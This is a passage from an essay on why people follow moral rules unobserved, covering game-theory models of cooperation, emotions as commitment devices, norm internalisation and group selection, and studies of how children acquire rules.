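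Life contains many games, however, and a player can apply a single attitude to other people in all of them instead of learning a separate habit for each. The researchers simulated populations of ten playing two versions of the game, and penalised each strategy for every separate number it needed. When the penalty was high enough and the players affected each other strongly enough, the population settled on a single nonzero α. That α was positive when mutual benefit and rivalry were equally strong and equally common.

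This result favours people who actually value the welfare of others, not just people who behave as if they did. The traveller who thinks that the owner should have his money may have the simplest kind of mind that can cope with all her dealings. But the result required the penalty for each extra number to be 100 to 200 times the penalty for working out best responses, which the researchers admit might seem unrealistically large. They also assumed that players know one another's preferences. And populations became spiteful even when strong rivalry made up only about a tenth of their dealings and the rest brought slight mutual benefit. An agent with one general attitude also still works out her best response every time, so the penalty for complexity is a better argument for simple values than for following rules without thinking.

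Complexity might also reduce the number of stable outcomes that the folk theorem allows. In a village that shuns a family, everyone must notice who trades with the outcasts and who fails to shun those who do. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that a simpler strategy could spread if accepting the punishment is less of a burden than keeping track of such rules, but did not model this.

### Emotions as guarantees

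Even someone who could calculate every case perfectly and without effort would still have trouble being trusted. Trivers argued in 1971 that people should distrust someone who makes amends for a misdeed out of self-interest, because the same self-interest may lead him to cheat when nobody is likely to notice.

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt, anger and love can benefit people even though they make them act against their immediate interest, because others can tell who has them. Suppose a thief wants a briefcase worth $200, and its owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court to recover it. A calculating owner would let it go, so a thief who knows her character will steal it. An owner with a fierce temper would go to court regardless, so a thief who knows this will leave the briefcase alone, and her temper costs her nothing.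 Guilt is useful in a similar way, because people will trust a partner they know would feel too guilty to cheat them.

Frank expected a lasting mixture of honest people and cheats, because honest people check their partners only when cheats are common enough to make checking worthwhile. In the café game, suppose that an honest person can give up a quarter of a point to find out whether a partner is honest, and that she can always find one who is. She then earns 2.75 points. If she deals with whoever comes along, she earns 1 + 2*p* on average, where *p* is the share of honest people. Checking is therefore worthwhile only while *p* is below seven eighths. Above that, honest people stop checking and cheats out-earn them. Below it, honest people avoid the cheats, who have to deal with one another for 2 points each. With these numbers, the mixture would be about seven honest people to one cheat.

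The theory requires that people can recognise a cheat, and they seem to have some ability to do so. In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan let strangers talk for half an hour before they played a single prisoner's dilemma in private. About a quarter of all players defected, compared with more than half of those whose partners had predicted they would. Some players could discuss the game and make promises, so it isn't clear that emotions gave the defectors away.

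Some of the signals are also easy to fake. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* reports that game show contestants who started the laughter were more likely to cooperate, but laughing is presumably as easy for a cheat as for anyone else. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) let some players make unverified claims about how generous they had been. The ungenerous players lied, and later proved untrustworthy. Reliable evidence of generosity won more trust when the giver had not known that being generous could benefit her.

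Another objection to Frank is that a sincere emotion guarantees nothing about the future. Evolution could have produced people who truly love their partners but later leave them.

### Cooperating without looking

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, replaced Frank's assumption with one they think more realistic. They assume only that a person can't check how much she would lose by cooperating without appearing to check. For example, a colleague who asks how many pages a paper has before agreeing to proofread it shows that she is weighing the effort.

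In each round of the game, a player receives a sealed envelope containing the temptation, which is what she would gain by defecting in that round. She decides whether to open it, and then whether to cooperate. Her partner sees both choices and either stays or leaves. If he stays, another round follows with probability *w*.

Suppose that cooperating brings her 1 point a round and that *w* is 0.9. The temptation is 2 points nine times in ten, and 50 points otherwise. Cooperating for as long as the relationship lasts brings her 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. The average temptation is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 points. If she never looks, she can compare only this average with the 10 points, so she does better to cooperate. If she looks, she will sometimes find 50 points, far more than the relationship is worth to her. The table gives her expected total for each combination of strategies.

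| | Partner leaves if she looks | Partner leaves only if she defects | Partner always leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Look, but always cooperate | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Look, and cooperate only if the temptation is small | 5.9 | 31.1 | 5.9 |
| Always defect | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

If her partner leaves anyone who looks, her best strategy is to cooperate without looking. With these odds, he has a reason to leave lookers only if a defection harms him more than nine times as much as he gains each time she cooperates. Otherwise he would do better to put up with an occasional betrayal. As long as she never looks, his readiness to leave makes no difference to him, but Hoffman and colleagues show that he benefits from it if there is even a small chance that she will look.

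With the same payoffs, the argument works only when *w* is between about 0.85 and 0.98. Below that range, even the average temptation is worth more than the relationship. Above it, the relationship is worth more than 50 points, so her partner can trust her even if she looks.

Her partners also have to object to looking. Against someone who reacts only to defection, a player who looks and waits for the big prize can expect 31.1 points. If only some partners object to looking, at least 84 per cent must do so for cooperating without looking to remain her best strategy. General distrust is also stable, because she does best to defect if her partner always leaves, and he does best to leave if she always defects. When Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations from random starting points, some arrived at cooperation without looking and others at distrust. Cooperation without looking can therefore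 spread by learning or inheritance without anyone understanding why it is useful, but it is not guaranteed to.

In a variation of the model, the player who looks finds out how likely the relationship is to continue. This fits the café better, because if the traveller considered her position, she would learn that nobody there can ever reward or punish her. People at home may trust her because she doesn't stop to consider such things. Her payment still gains her nothing at the café, but the trait behind it benefits her at home, provided that people there can tell she has it. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the same reasoning to a game without repetition, in which not looking makes someone more attractive as a partner.

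### Rules that allow no excuses

People may also distrust someone who makes exceptions for good reasons, since they often can't check the reasons. Suppose two flatmates agree to clean when they feel able to. If one says she is overwhelmed with work, the other can't tell whether that's true or she is just being lazy. Fixed cleaning days would remove the doubt.

Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, modelled the choice between a flexible norm, which excuses people who seem to be in difficulty, and a rigid norm, which excuses nobody. People first decide whether to contribute to a common project, and then meet strangers who decide whether to trust them. In the paper's example, contributing lowers a person's payoff by 0.5 normally and by 2 in real difficulty, which occurs one time in five. Each contribution is worth 0.75 to the group, so it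 would be better for people in difficulty not to contribute. A stranger's trust is worth 2.

Suppose that 40 per cent of those who shirk can pass for people in difficulty. Under the flexible norm, shirkers then lose a stranger's trust only 60 per cent of the time. A person with no real excuse will contribute if she values a point in the next round at 0.5/(0.6 × 2), or about 0.42, of a point now, or more. Under the rigid norm, shirkers always lose that trust, so the threshold is 0.5/2, or 0.25. People who value a point in the next round at between 0.25 and 0.42 of a point now will contribute under the rigid norm but shirk under the flexible one.

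The rigid norm is wasteful, because very patient people contribute even when they are in real difficulty. But it can sustain trust where the flexible norm fails because people are too impatient or their excuses are too hard to check. Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore expect more flexibility among family and friends than among strangers.

Neither norm's stability depends on whether the contribution benefits the group. A contribution that helped nobody would sustain either norm equally well, because it serves to show that the contributor is patient enough to be trustworthy. The model can therefore explain pointless displays of loyalty as easily as honest dealing, and it can't show which rules are worth having.

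### Whether people trust those who don't calculate

In one study that Hoffman and colleagues cite, readers thought better of people who returned a lost wallet immediately than of people who hesitated first. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested for the same effect in two experiments with games played for money. In one, participants chose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. People who cooperated this way were trusted more and proved more trustworthy.

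In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the cost-checking experiment with 1,306 pairs of players. The first player in each pair read that someone had lost 10 pence to a cheat, and could pay to help the victim. She knew the price was between nothing and 10 pence, and could check the exact amount before deciding. The second player then decided how much of another 10 pence to entrust to her. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and she decided how much to return.

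Of the first players, 78 per cent checked the price when the second player couldn't see whether they had, and 69 per cent checked when he could. So people were less likely to check when observed, but most still did. They lost little by checking. Observers entrusted 63.4 per cent of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 60.6 per cent to helpers who had. This difference was not statistically significant, although a Bayesian analysis of the same data gave it some support. Among participants who understood the rules best, the figures were 68.3 and 62.7 per cent, a difference that was just significant. People who punished the cheat without checking the price gained no extra trust.

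In the worked example, cooperation without looking needed 84 per cent of partners to leave anyone who looked, and these observers were far less strict. The comparison is a little unfair because, under the model, people won't mind calculation when the temptation is small, and 10 pence is a small one. A proper test would need stakes high enough to ruin a relationship, which would be hard to arrange.

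### Whether cooperation is the first impulse

If decent conduct is a habit that saves people from calculating, they might behave better when they have no time to think. In *The Cost of Cooperating*, Rand asks whether people must deliberate to overcome selfish impulses, or are inclined to cooperate until deliberation makes them selfish. Rand, Greene and Nowak argued for the second in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012). They suggested that people learn to cooperate in daily life, where it usually benefits them, and bring the habit into the laboratory.

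Participants could put money into a pool, which the experimenters multiplied and divided equally among the group. Each could make the most money by contributing nothing. Nautilus' *Selfishness Is Learned* describes how the researchers encouraged intuition or deliberation in two experiments and put half the participants under time pressure in two others. In the remaining experiments, people took as long as they liked. In one of the time-pressure experiments, people who obeyed an instruction to decide within ten seconds gave 15.3 percentage points more than those who obeyed an instruction to wait.

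Bouwmeester and colleagues repeated that experiment in 21 laboratories for a *Registered Replication Report* (2017). About two thirds of the participants who had to hurry missed the deadline. Without them, and without the few who were told to wait but didn't, those under time pressure gave 10.4 points more. But people who manage to answer in time may differ from people who don't, so leaving out the slow ones undermines the random assignment. With everyone included, those under time pressure gave 0.4 points less, whereas in the original data, analysed the same way, they gave 8.6 points more. Time pressure itself therefore probably didn't make people more generous.

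A later meta-analysis, *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited* (2020), points the same way. Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments covering 29,315 participants. They found a small positive effect of intuition on cooperation, but detected none when they excluded six experiments that had prompted people to rely on emotion.

This counts against the idea that decency is a habit which thinking undermines. It counts less against the envelope model, which depends on what partners infer from seeing someone calculate. However, Hoffman and colleagues offered their model partly to explain intuitive cooperation, which may not exist.

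### Keeping the rule when it doesn't pay

The player who never opens her envelope benefits because she would cooperate even on the days when it contains 50 points. On those days, judged by her own goals, she would do better to take the points and lose the relationship. But if she were willing to do that, she would have a reason to look, which would give her partner a reason to leave.

This makes it hard to acquire the disposition for the sake of the benefit. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar difficulty in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You will have the money before the afternoon comes, and you don't have to drink the toxin to keep it. But you know that by then you will have no reason to drink it, so it is hard to see how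 you could sincerely intend to. David Gauthier used the idea of a "constrained maximiser", who keeps agreements with others of the same disposition, to try to show that a rational person could choose such a disposition.

Most people may never face the choice. A child who learns to pay for what she takes before she can work out how the rule benefits her did not adopt it for those benefits, so she has no reason to drop it when they end. Gintis's model of internalised norms relies on this kind of learning. The traveller may have learned the rule the same way, and it may have benefited her all her life.

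If the only reason for having the rule is that it benefits her, none of this gives her a reason to pay at the café. Defenders of the justification reading therefore still have to answer their critic.

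## Whose interest internalised norms serve

The traveller learned to pay for what she takes before she could judge the rule, and now she simply wants to pay. It is doubtful whether this makes paying part of her own strategy. The rule may have lasted because it benefits people like her, but it may also have lasted because it led them to have more children, because it helped their village, or because café owners taught it to other people's children.

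### A change in what a person wants

People internalise a norm when they come to follow it for its own sake, with guilt or shame enforcing it as well as outside reward and punishment. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, Gintis (2003) distinguished beliefs about what an action will lead to from values, which are the goals of action. Someone who internalises a norm acquires a new value. If she has internalised honesty, for instance, she will sometimes tell the truth even when a lie would get her more of everything else she wants.

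Fear and conformity can produce the same behaviour as an internalised norm. A formula in *Modelling social norms* weighs material gain against discomfort at acting against one's own standards, the disapproval of peers, the pull of what everybody else does, and pressure from an authority. Only the discomfort comes from an internalised norm, and it equals *A*/2 times the square of the gap between what a person does and what she thinks right, where *A* is a weight. If paying counts as 1, leaving without paying counts as 0, and the lunch is worth one point, as in the café game, then the traveller's discomfort at leaving is *A*/2. She therefore pays if *A* is more than 2, even with nobody there. A diner who only fears the owner pays when the owner is watching, and a conformist pays when the other diners do.

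Habits also persist when nobody is watching, so telling them apart from internalised norms requires a different test. A diner who pays purely out of habit and forgets one day will be pleased to have saved the money when she notices. If she has internalised the norm, she will feel guilty and may go back to pay. She is also likely to be indignant if she sees somebody else leave without paying, because, as *How we learn social norms* points out, people who have internalised a norm react emotionally when others break it.

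### The price of being teachable

Natural selection may favour people who absorb norms even when those norms lead them into real sacrifices. Herbert Simon explained how in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990). Humans depend on what they learn from others, and some accept teaching more readily than others, a trait Simon called docility. Suppose a docile person has *d* extra offspring on average because of the skills and manners she learns, but *c* fewer because of the sacrifices society also teaches her to make. Everyone benefits from the sacrifices, docile or not, so that benefit doesn't affect who leaves more offspring. Docile people therefore become more common as long as *d* is greater than *c*.

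Simon described the sacrifices as a tax on the benefits of docility. People can't easily avoid it, because they can't tell which lessons are good for them, and anyone who checked every lesson before accepting it would lose much of the advantage of being teachable. He added that people are born with the tendency to be docile, and that if they chose it instead, one might call their altruism enlightened selfishness.

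The argument requires *d* to be positive, so what society teaches must on the whole be better than what people would work out for themselves. *Simon's Selection Theory* identifies this assumption, that social organisations know better than individuals, as critical. The assumption seems safe for cooking and toolmaking, but less so for medicine during most of history.

Simon's argument also has a gap, because it compares docile altruists only with people who learn little and sacrifice nothing. Somebody who learned the skills but ignored the sacrifices would gain *d*, lose nothing, and leave more offspring than either. Simon's answer is that people can't separate the two kinds of lesson, but Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, object that many sacrifices are obvious. People can see that going to war is dangerous, and the traveller can read the price of lunch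 on the menu. Simon did say that guilt and shame also enforce behaviour that people know is bad for them. That fits the traveller, but it doesn't explain why selection hasn't produced people who feel guilty only about breaking the rules that benefit them.

### Gintis's model

Gintis turned Simon's idea into a model that includes the person who learns only what is good for her. A single copy of one version of a gene lets its carrier internalise norms. The mental equipment this requires lowers the carrier's fitness by a fraction *u*. A useful norm, such as working hard or keeping clean, raises fitness by a fraction *t*. An altruistic norm lowers the fitness of those who follow it by a fraction *s* and benefits their whole group. The table uses *u* = 0.05, *t* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.03, and leaves out the benefit to the group, which all its members share.

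| | Fitness |
|---|---|
| No gene and no norms | 1 |
| Gene, but no norms | 0.95 |
| Gene and altruistic norm only | 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.92 |
| Gene and both norms | 0.95 × 0.97 × 1.2 ≈ 1.11 |
| Gene and useful norm only | 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 |

People with both norms do better than people with neither, so selection keeps the gene even though the altruistic norm by itself harms those who hold it. This is the hitchhiking in Gintis's title. But people with only the useful norm do best, so something else must sustain the altruistic norm.

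In the model, the norm can persist because people other than the parents also teach it. Children who don't learn the altruistic norm from their parents may still be converted by neighbours, schools and rituals. When nearly everyone follows the norm, a share *g* of these children convert. Let *g* be 0.1, and suppose that 1,000 people in a large population of steady size lack the norm. They have slightly more offspring than the others, so without this teaching about 1,000/0.97, or 1,031, of the next generation would lack it too. Teaching converts a tenth of these, which leaves 928. A generation later there are 861. The norm persists whenever *s* is less than *g*, because conversion then removes more people from this group than its higher reproduction adds.

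A population without the gene or the norms can also be stable. If a pioneer with the gene and the useful norm appears in such a population, she marries somebody with neither. In a population of steady size, couples have two children on average, one of whom inherits the gene and has an even chance of learning the norm at home. Practically nobody else can teach it. The pioneer has a fitness of 1.14, so she leaves on average only 0.57 children with both the gene and the norm. Carriers who don't learn the norm have a fitness of 0.95, so they dwindle as well.

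When the pioneers are few and marry at random, they fail if (1 + *t*)(1 − *u*) is less than 2, so internalisation could spread only if the useful norm more than doubled their offspring. It could also spread if internalisers married each other, but with these numbers they would have to do so at least three times in four. Gintis adds that the gene might have other benefits, or that parents might pass on the norm more often than not. Without any of these conditions, a population could remain without norms even though everyone in it would have more offspring with them.

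Gintis argues that people need new goals, and can't just follow each norm for as long as it suits them, because their existing wants go out of date. People want things that were roughly correlated with having offspring in the past, rather than as many offspring as possible, and culture changes too fast for genes to keep those wants current. Teaching can change them within a generation. A person without the gene for internalising norms could still imitate an industrious neighbour, but she doesn't want to.

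### Why costly norms might help the group

The condition that *s* is less than *g* can hold even if the costly norm does no good. A norm of fighting duels would persist under the same condition as a norm of rescuing strangers. *The Evolution of Norms* mentions codes of revenge and vendetta as a problem for the view that all norms benefit the groups that have them.

Gintis turned to group selection to explain why most norms that require sacrifice nevertheless seem to help. Prosocial World (2025) describes this as selection among groups, in contrast to selection among individuals within a group. The two can work in opposite directions. Take two villages of 100 people, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20. Suppose that everybody leaves one child plus half the share of altruists in her village, which makes 1.4 children in the first village and 1.1 in the second, except that altruists leave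 0.1 fewer. In the first village, the altruists leave 104 of the 132 children, or 79 per cent. In the second, they leave 20 of the 108, or 19 per cent. If children take after their parents, the share of altruists has fallen in each village but risen from 50 to 52 per cent across both.

Altruism eventually dies out in every village if the villages stay apart for ever, but if people move between them too freely, the villages become too alike for group selection to work. Culture reduces the second problem, because migrants keep their genes but can adopt the norms of the place they move to.

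To test the argument, Gintis simulated 256 groups that each began with 100 people. Each group had its own costly norm, which, if everyone followed it, could change each member's fitness by between −1 and +1. Typically, 5 per cent of each group moved to a neighbouring group every round. Gintis assumed that these migrants dropped their costly norm, which worked against altruism. The share of people following such norms rose from 10 per cent to more than 85 per cent, and the norms' average effect on fitness rose from about zero to more than 0.9. No group with a harmful norm survived. Faster population growth was enough to produce this result, without successful groups having to replace failed ones.

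An effect of +1 roughly doubles a person's offspring, though, and few real norms can be that valuable. The simulation shows the direction of group selection but not how strongly it acted on actual human groups.

### Who does the enforcing

A norm of always doing one's share may reduce fitness too much to last. If following it lowers fitness by 0.2 and *g* is 0.1, people drop the norm. Gintis pointed out that a norm of punishing shirkers can lower fitness much less, since the punishers divide the work and act only when somebody shirks. If 80 per cent of the group are ready to punish and 5 per cent shirk, each punisher loses 0.05 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.0125, in fitness, which is well below *g*.

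Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, also found that punishment matters. In their simulations, people could join in collective work and punish those who didn't. At first they cared only about material payoffs, but a tendency to value norms for their own sake evolved under a wide range of conditions, and much more easily when groups promoted the punishment of free riders. Promoting only participation had little effect. Most people ended up internalising norms moderately, but some populations also contained a few who would make extreme sacrifices for the group and a few whom norms didn't influence at all.

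In *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, Kido and Takezawa extended this model and varied the value of cooperating and of punishing under the norm. When the value of cooperating was at its maximum and the value of punishing was half that, only about 3 per cent of people cooperated, probably because free riders exploited anyone who had internalised the norm. Where punishment did sustain cooperation, the population split into vigilantes, who had internalised the norm of punishing, and selfish people, who cooperated because the threat of punishment made it their best option. The selfish people enjoyed the same orderly society without helping to enforce it. When people already had a tendency to conform, which had evolved for other purposes, cooperation arose under many more conditions, usually through conformity at first and through punishment later.

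Punishment can't explain the traveller's conduct, because nobody sees it. Odouard and colleagues included this problem in their simulations by letting half of all actions go unobserved. Groups competed, and members withheld benefits from anyone they caught defecting. Internalisers never made up more than about a third of the population on average, and they raised cooperation most when they were only about a tenth of it. They set off periods of cooperation and made them last longer by following the majority of their own group, though they didn't necessarily cooperate more than others. If 60 per cent of one group cooperate and 40 per cent of another, internalisers push the first group towards full cooperation and the second towards full defection, which increases the differences between groups that group selection acts on.

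But an "internaliser" in this model is someone who does what most of her group does, even when it leaves her worse off. If the group starts defecting, so does she. By the definition used here, that is closer to conformity than to having a norm of one's own. The simulations are therefore better at explaining why a person might pay unobserved in a village where most people pay than why she would still pay after moving to a village where most people cheat.

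### Acting as if others would do the same

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2016), in *Morality*, reached a kind of moral motive without group selection. They asked which preferences would survive if people acted on their preferences, couldn't see anyone else's, and reproduced according to their material payoffs. The answer was a preference that weighs a person's actual payoff against the payoff she would get if others acted as she does. For two players it is

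(1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*),

where π(*x*, *y*) is her material payoff from doing *x* when the other does *y*, and κ is her degree of morality, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for someone who considers only what would happen if both did the same. They take the second part from Kant's principle that one should act only on maxims one could will as universal law.

The standard payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If her opponent cooperates, she values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 4(1 − κ) + 2κ, or 4 − 2κ. If her opponent defects, she values cooperating at (1 − κ) + 3κ, or 1 + 2κ, and defecting at 2. In both cases she cooperates if κ is more than one half.

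Selection favours a κ equal to *r*, the share of a person's meetings that are with her own type instead of random. Cooperation therefore again needs *r* to exceed one half. If *r* is one quarter, people will give some weight to Kant's question but still leave without paying. So selection produces a moral motive, but only one as strong as benefits the people who have it.

The motive also differs from concern for others. Suppose a river can absorb the waste of up to half the households in a large village without harming anyone. If nobody else uses the river, a household that cares only about its neighbours' welfare can tip its rubbish in with a clear conscience. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) extends Alger and Weibull's preference to many people, each of whom imagines that every other person switches to her choice with probability κ. A household with a κ of 0.6 imagines about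 six in ten neighbours tipping too, which is more than the river can absorb, so it keeps its rubbish out, provided that it would lose more from a fouled river than it gains by tipping.

In simpler dilemmas, the two motives can produce the same conduct. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) points out that when individuals of the same type interact with each other often enough in a symmetric dilemma, selection favours the same cooperation that people would achieve if each tried to benefit the others. An observer who saw only this conduct couldn't tell which motive produced it.

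### The interests of the teachers

Gintis's model depends on people who teach norms to other people's children, and he acknowledges that such teaching generally leaves the teacher worse off and benefits others. If so, the teaching is itself altruistic and needs explaining. Simon suggests that docile people learn to teach and enforce norms as part of proper behaviour. A simpler explanation, at least for some norms, is that the teachers gain. A café owner who persuades the town's children that honest people pay for their meals will have fewer unpaid bills, whether or not the lesson benefits the children.

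But then teachers have a reason to spread whatever norms suit them. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, propose that the content of rules largely reflects the competing parties' ability to enforce them. *Authority matters* observes that norms often go against individuals' immediate interests and serve society as a whole or its powerful members. Suppose landlords teach tenants that it is shameful to question the rent. If obeying lowers the tenants' fitness by 3 per cent and teaching converts a tenth of those who didn't learn the norm at home, it persists just as well as honesty does.

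Teachers can demand only so much, because people who absorb norms that lower their fitness too far do worse than people who absorb none. With the numbers used above, the limit is 1 − 1/1.14, or about 12 per cent of fitness, if *g* is high enough for the norm to last. That leaves a good deal of room for exploitation. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* models people who can internalise a norm of cooperation, and who first produce something together and then fight in pairs over the shares. In the model, societies that started out equal became both cooperative and hierarchical.

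Teachers may also influence how much people care about norms in general. *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (2025) models people who learn from others how much weight to give to conforming and to acting on their own beliefs, while their beliefs and conduct also change. If that is realistic, the traveller's readiness to feel guilty may come from other people as much as the rule does.

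### Conventions or internalised rules

The philosophers Russell Hardin and Gerald Gaus disagreed about whether social order needs internalised norms. As Gaus presents the dispute, Hardin thought cooperation rests mainly on conventions that people follow largely out of self-interest, and regarded appeals to moral commitment as weak and somewhat dubious. His view easily explains why people drive on the same side of the road as everyone else, since nobody gains by doing otherwise.

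Gaus held that internalised moral rules are fundamental even in small groups. To have internalised such a rule, a person must recognise that it applies, endorse it, and typically be moved to follow it instead of simply pursuing her own goals. She must also believe that enough of her group follow it and expect her to. He cites simulations by Samuel Bowles and Gintis in which, with even a small rate of mistakes, direct reciprocity seldom produced cooperation in groups of more than 10 and almost never in groups of more than 15.

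Gaus describes a more telling experiment, the power-to-take game, in which one player decides how much of another's money to take and the victim can destroy some of it before it is taken. When victims retaliated, takers who had thought their original demand unfair took less in the next round, but those who had not thought it unfair did not reduce their demands. If people responded only to incentives, both groups should have reacted to the loss in the same way. The takers' opinions weren't assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is hard to explain if norms are only predictions about what others will do.

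Hardin's view is more plausible as an account of some people than of everyone. Gaus himself notes that plausible models of internalisation often end with a mixture of internalisers and opportunists, as Kido and Takezawa's does. In such a population, the opportunists behave as Hardin expected, but partly because other people have internalised the norms that the opportunists follow.

### Does the individual gain?

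J. McKenzie Alexander argued that the norms that come to dominate social life promote individual well-being. In his review of Alexander, Gintis denied that all moral rules arose because they raised individual fitness. He claimed that every plausible model of how human morality evolved involves group selection, and that this selection produced truly altruistic genetic predispositions. This claim goes further than his own 2003 model, which includes a gene for absorbing norms but none for altruism. In that model, norms that lower their followers' fitness can persist without any competition between groups.

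How readily people copy success strongly affects which norms survive. Gintis extended his model so that each person has some chance of comparing herself with a randomly chosen person and switching to that person's norms if they bring higher fitness. The altruistic norm then survives only if this chance is below (*g* − *s*)/(1 − *g*), which is about 8 per cent with the values above. In Alexander's simulations of bargaining between neighbours, everyone made such comparisons in every generation. This spread fair division because fair players earned more, but in Gintis's model that much copying would eliminate any norm that cost its followers something. Alexander's conclusion is therefore more plausible for norms whose costs and benefits people can see in their neighbours' lives, such as how to split a catch, than for norms whose effects are slow or hidden.

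The two also measure gain differently. Gintis's *t* and *s* are gains and losses of offspring, while Alexander is concerned with how well people's lives go for them. Gintis even says that doing the right thing makes most people happier than an immoral act that brings immediate pleasure, which he attributes to their social predispositions and concern for their self-image.

If he is right, morality benefits people partly because they already care about it. Before the traveller internalised the rule, she would have gained nothing by paying an owner she would never see again. Now that she wants him to have his money, paying serves her own goals. A diner who never internalised the rule has no such goal, so the traveller's satisfaction gives him no reason to pay.

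## How children take on rules before they know the reasons

When the traveller was four, her father told her not to eat a bun until they had paid for it. She could have obeyed without knowing that the rule would benefit her, that it benefited the village, or why it did either. A child can know one of these things without knowing the others. If she trusts her father, she may believe that the rule is good for her without knowing how. She may also see that the baker needs the money, but not suspect that a reputation for honesty will one day get her credit.

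The claim that children adopt moral strategies before understanding them requires only that they don't know why the rules benefit them. It would still hold if four-year-olds thought every rule was for their own good. But if the claim is also meant to explain why the traveller still pays at the café, she can't have adopted the rule because it benefited her, even if she knew that it did. In either case, it matters little whether she understood that the village benefits.

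### Piaget and Kohlberg

The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that young children follow rules because they respect the people who make them. For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he played marbles with Swiss boys and asked them where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. The younger boys tended to say that the rules came from their elders and that changing them would be wrong, although they often broke them in play. By about the age of ten, boys saw the rules as an agreement that the players could change if everyone consented.

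Piaget attributed the change to children's relationships with adults and friends. Adults know more than a small child and can make her obey, so she accepts their rules as given. Her friends can't force their rules on her, so they have to reach agreement, and she learns what rules are for by doing so. Piaget's account supports the claim only for the early years. In Gintis's model, the values people absorb as children stay with them, whereas Piaget expected children to outgrow their unquestioning respect for rules.

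Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's work by asking people about dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife, and classifying the reasons they gave. At the first of his six stages, people judge an act right if it avoids punishment. At the second, they judge it right if it serves their own needs, which includes helping those who will help them back. At later stages, they appeal to other people's approval, then to law, and finally to general principles.

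A child at Kohlberg's first stage thinks a rule benefits her because obeying it avoids punishment. She sees only this immediate benefit, so she has no reason to obey when nobody is watching. The second stage resembles tit for tat. In Kohlberg's account, children start with the advantages of a rule and gradually find other reasons to follow it, which fits poorly with the claim that they absorb the rule first and discover its advantages later, if at all.

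Both men relied on what children could put into words. Vaish and Tomasello point out in *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality* that Piaget said in his preface he was studying moral judgement, not moral behaviour or sentiments. A child who can't explain why stealing is wrong may still refuse to steal, so later researchers watched what younger children did.

### Obeying with and without reminders

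Grazyna Kochanska and Nazan Aksan (1995) observed mothers asking their children, aged between about two and three and a half, to tidy up some toys and to leave other, more attractive toys alone. Some children took on the task as if it were their own idea and needed no reminders, which Kochanska called committed compliance. Others did as their mothers asked but needed constant prompting, which is called situational compliance. Children who showed more committed compliance were also more likely to keep to the rule when their mothers had left them alone, but situational compliance did not predict this.

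Committed compliance looks like an early form of what the traveller does at the café, and it appears long before a child could say how tidiness will benefit her. But the correlation doesn't show that committed compliance produces internalised norms. Kochanska and Aksan also found more committed compliance where mother and child enjoyed each other's company, and a warm relationship might produce both the compliance and the norms. It is also unclear whether a two-year-old has grasped a rule. Vaish and Tomasello note that a toddler who responds to "We don't hit other children" may only be doing what this adult wants at this moment.

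### Copying steps that seem pointless

Some practices are useful even though the people who follow them don't know why. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich described how people in the Amazon spend days grating, washing and waiting to prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste, so a cook who only boiled it would notice nothing wrong until years of eating the poison had made her family ill. A child does better to copy the whole procedure than to drop the steps she can't explain.

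Chudek and Henrich, in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, argue that dependence on this kind of knowledge led humans to evolve a norm psychology, a set of mental abilities and motives for recognising a community's rules, remembering and obeying them, and objecting when others break them. They cite experiments in which children from diverse societies copied an adult's apparently unnecessary actions, although they could have left them out. Chimpanzees in the same situations left them out. Children also prefer to copy people who are skilled, successful, confident or admired, or who speak the way their own families do.

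These experiments don't settle how much of the tendency is innate. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, researchers in this field tend to leave open whether people inherit any particular norms, but hold that natural selection has tailored the processes by which people learn norms. Children might instead learn from experience that copying adults usually turns out well.

*Culture‐Gene Coevolution, Large‐Scale Cooperation and the Shaping of Human Social Psychology*, by Chudek, Zhao and Henrich, comes closest of these accounts to the claim that moral codes are internalised strategy. They apply the familiar argument for rules over calculation to internalised norms. They think following these norms serves an individual better, on average, than deliberating over each decision, even though she will sometimes lose by it. On this view, a child can benefit from a rule without understanding its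 benefits.

The argument depends on the community already enforcing its rules, because enforcement makes them a good guide to anyone's advantage. But communities also enforce harmful customs, and Chudek and Henrich give the example of deforming infants' skulls. A child who readily copies what she doesn't understand will copy such customs too.

They also write that people who have acquired norms have to think in order to break them. That seems too strong, given how little evidence there is that people cooperate more when they rely on intuition.

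### Correcting a puppet

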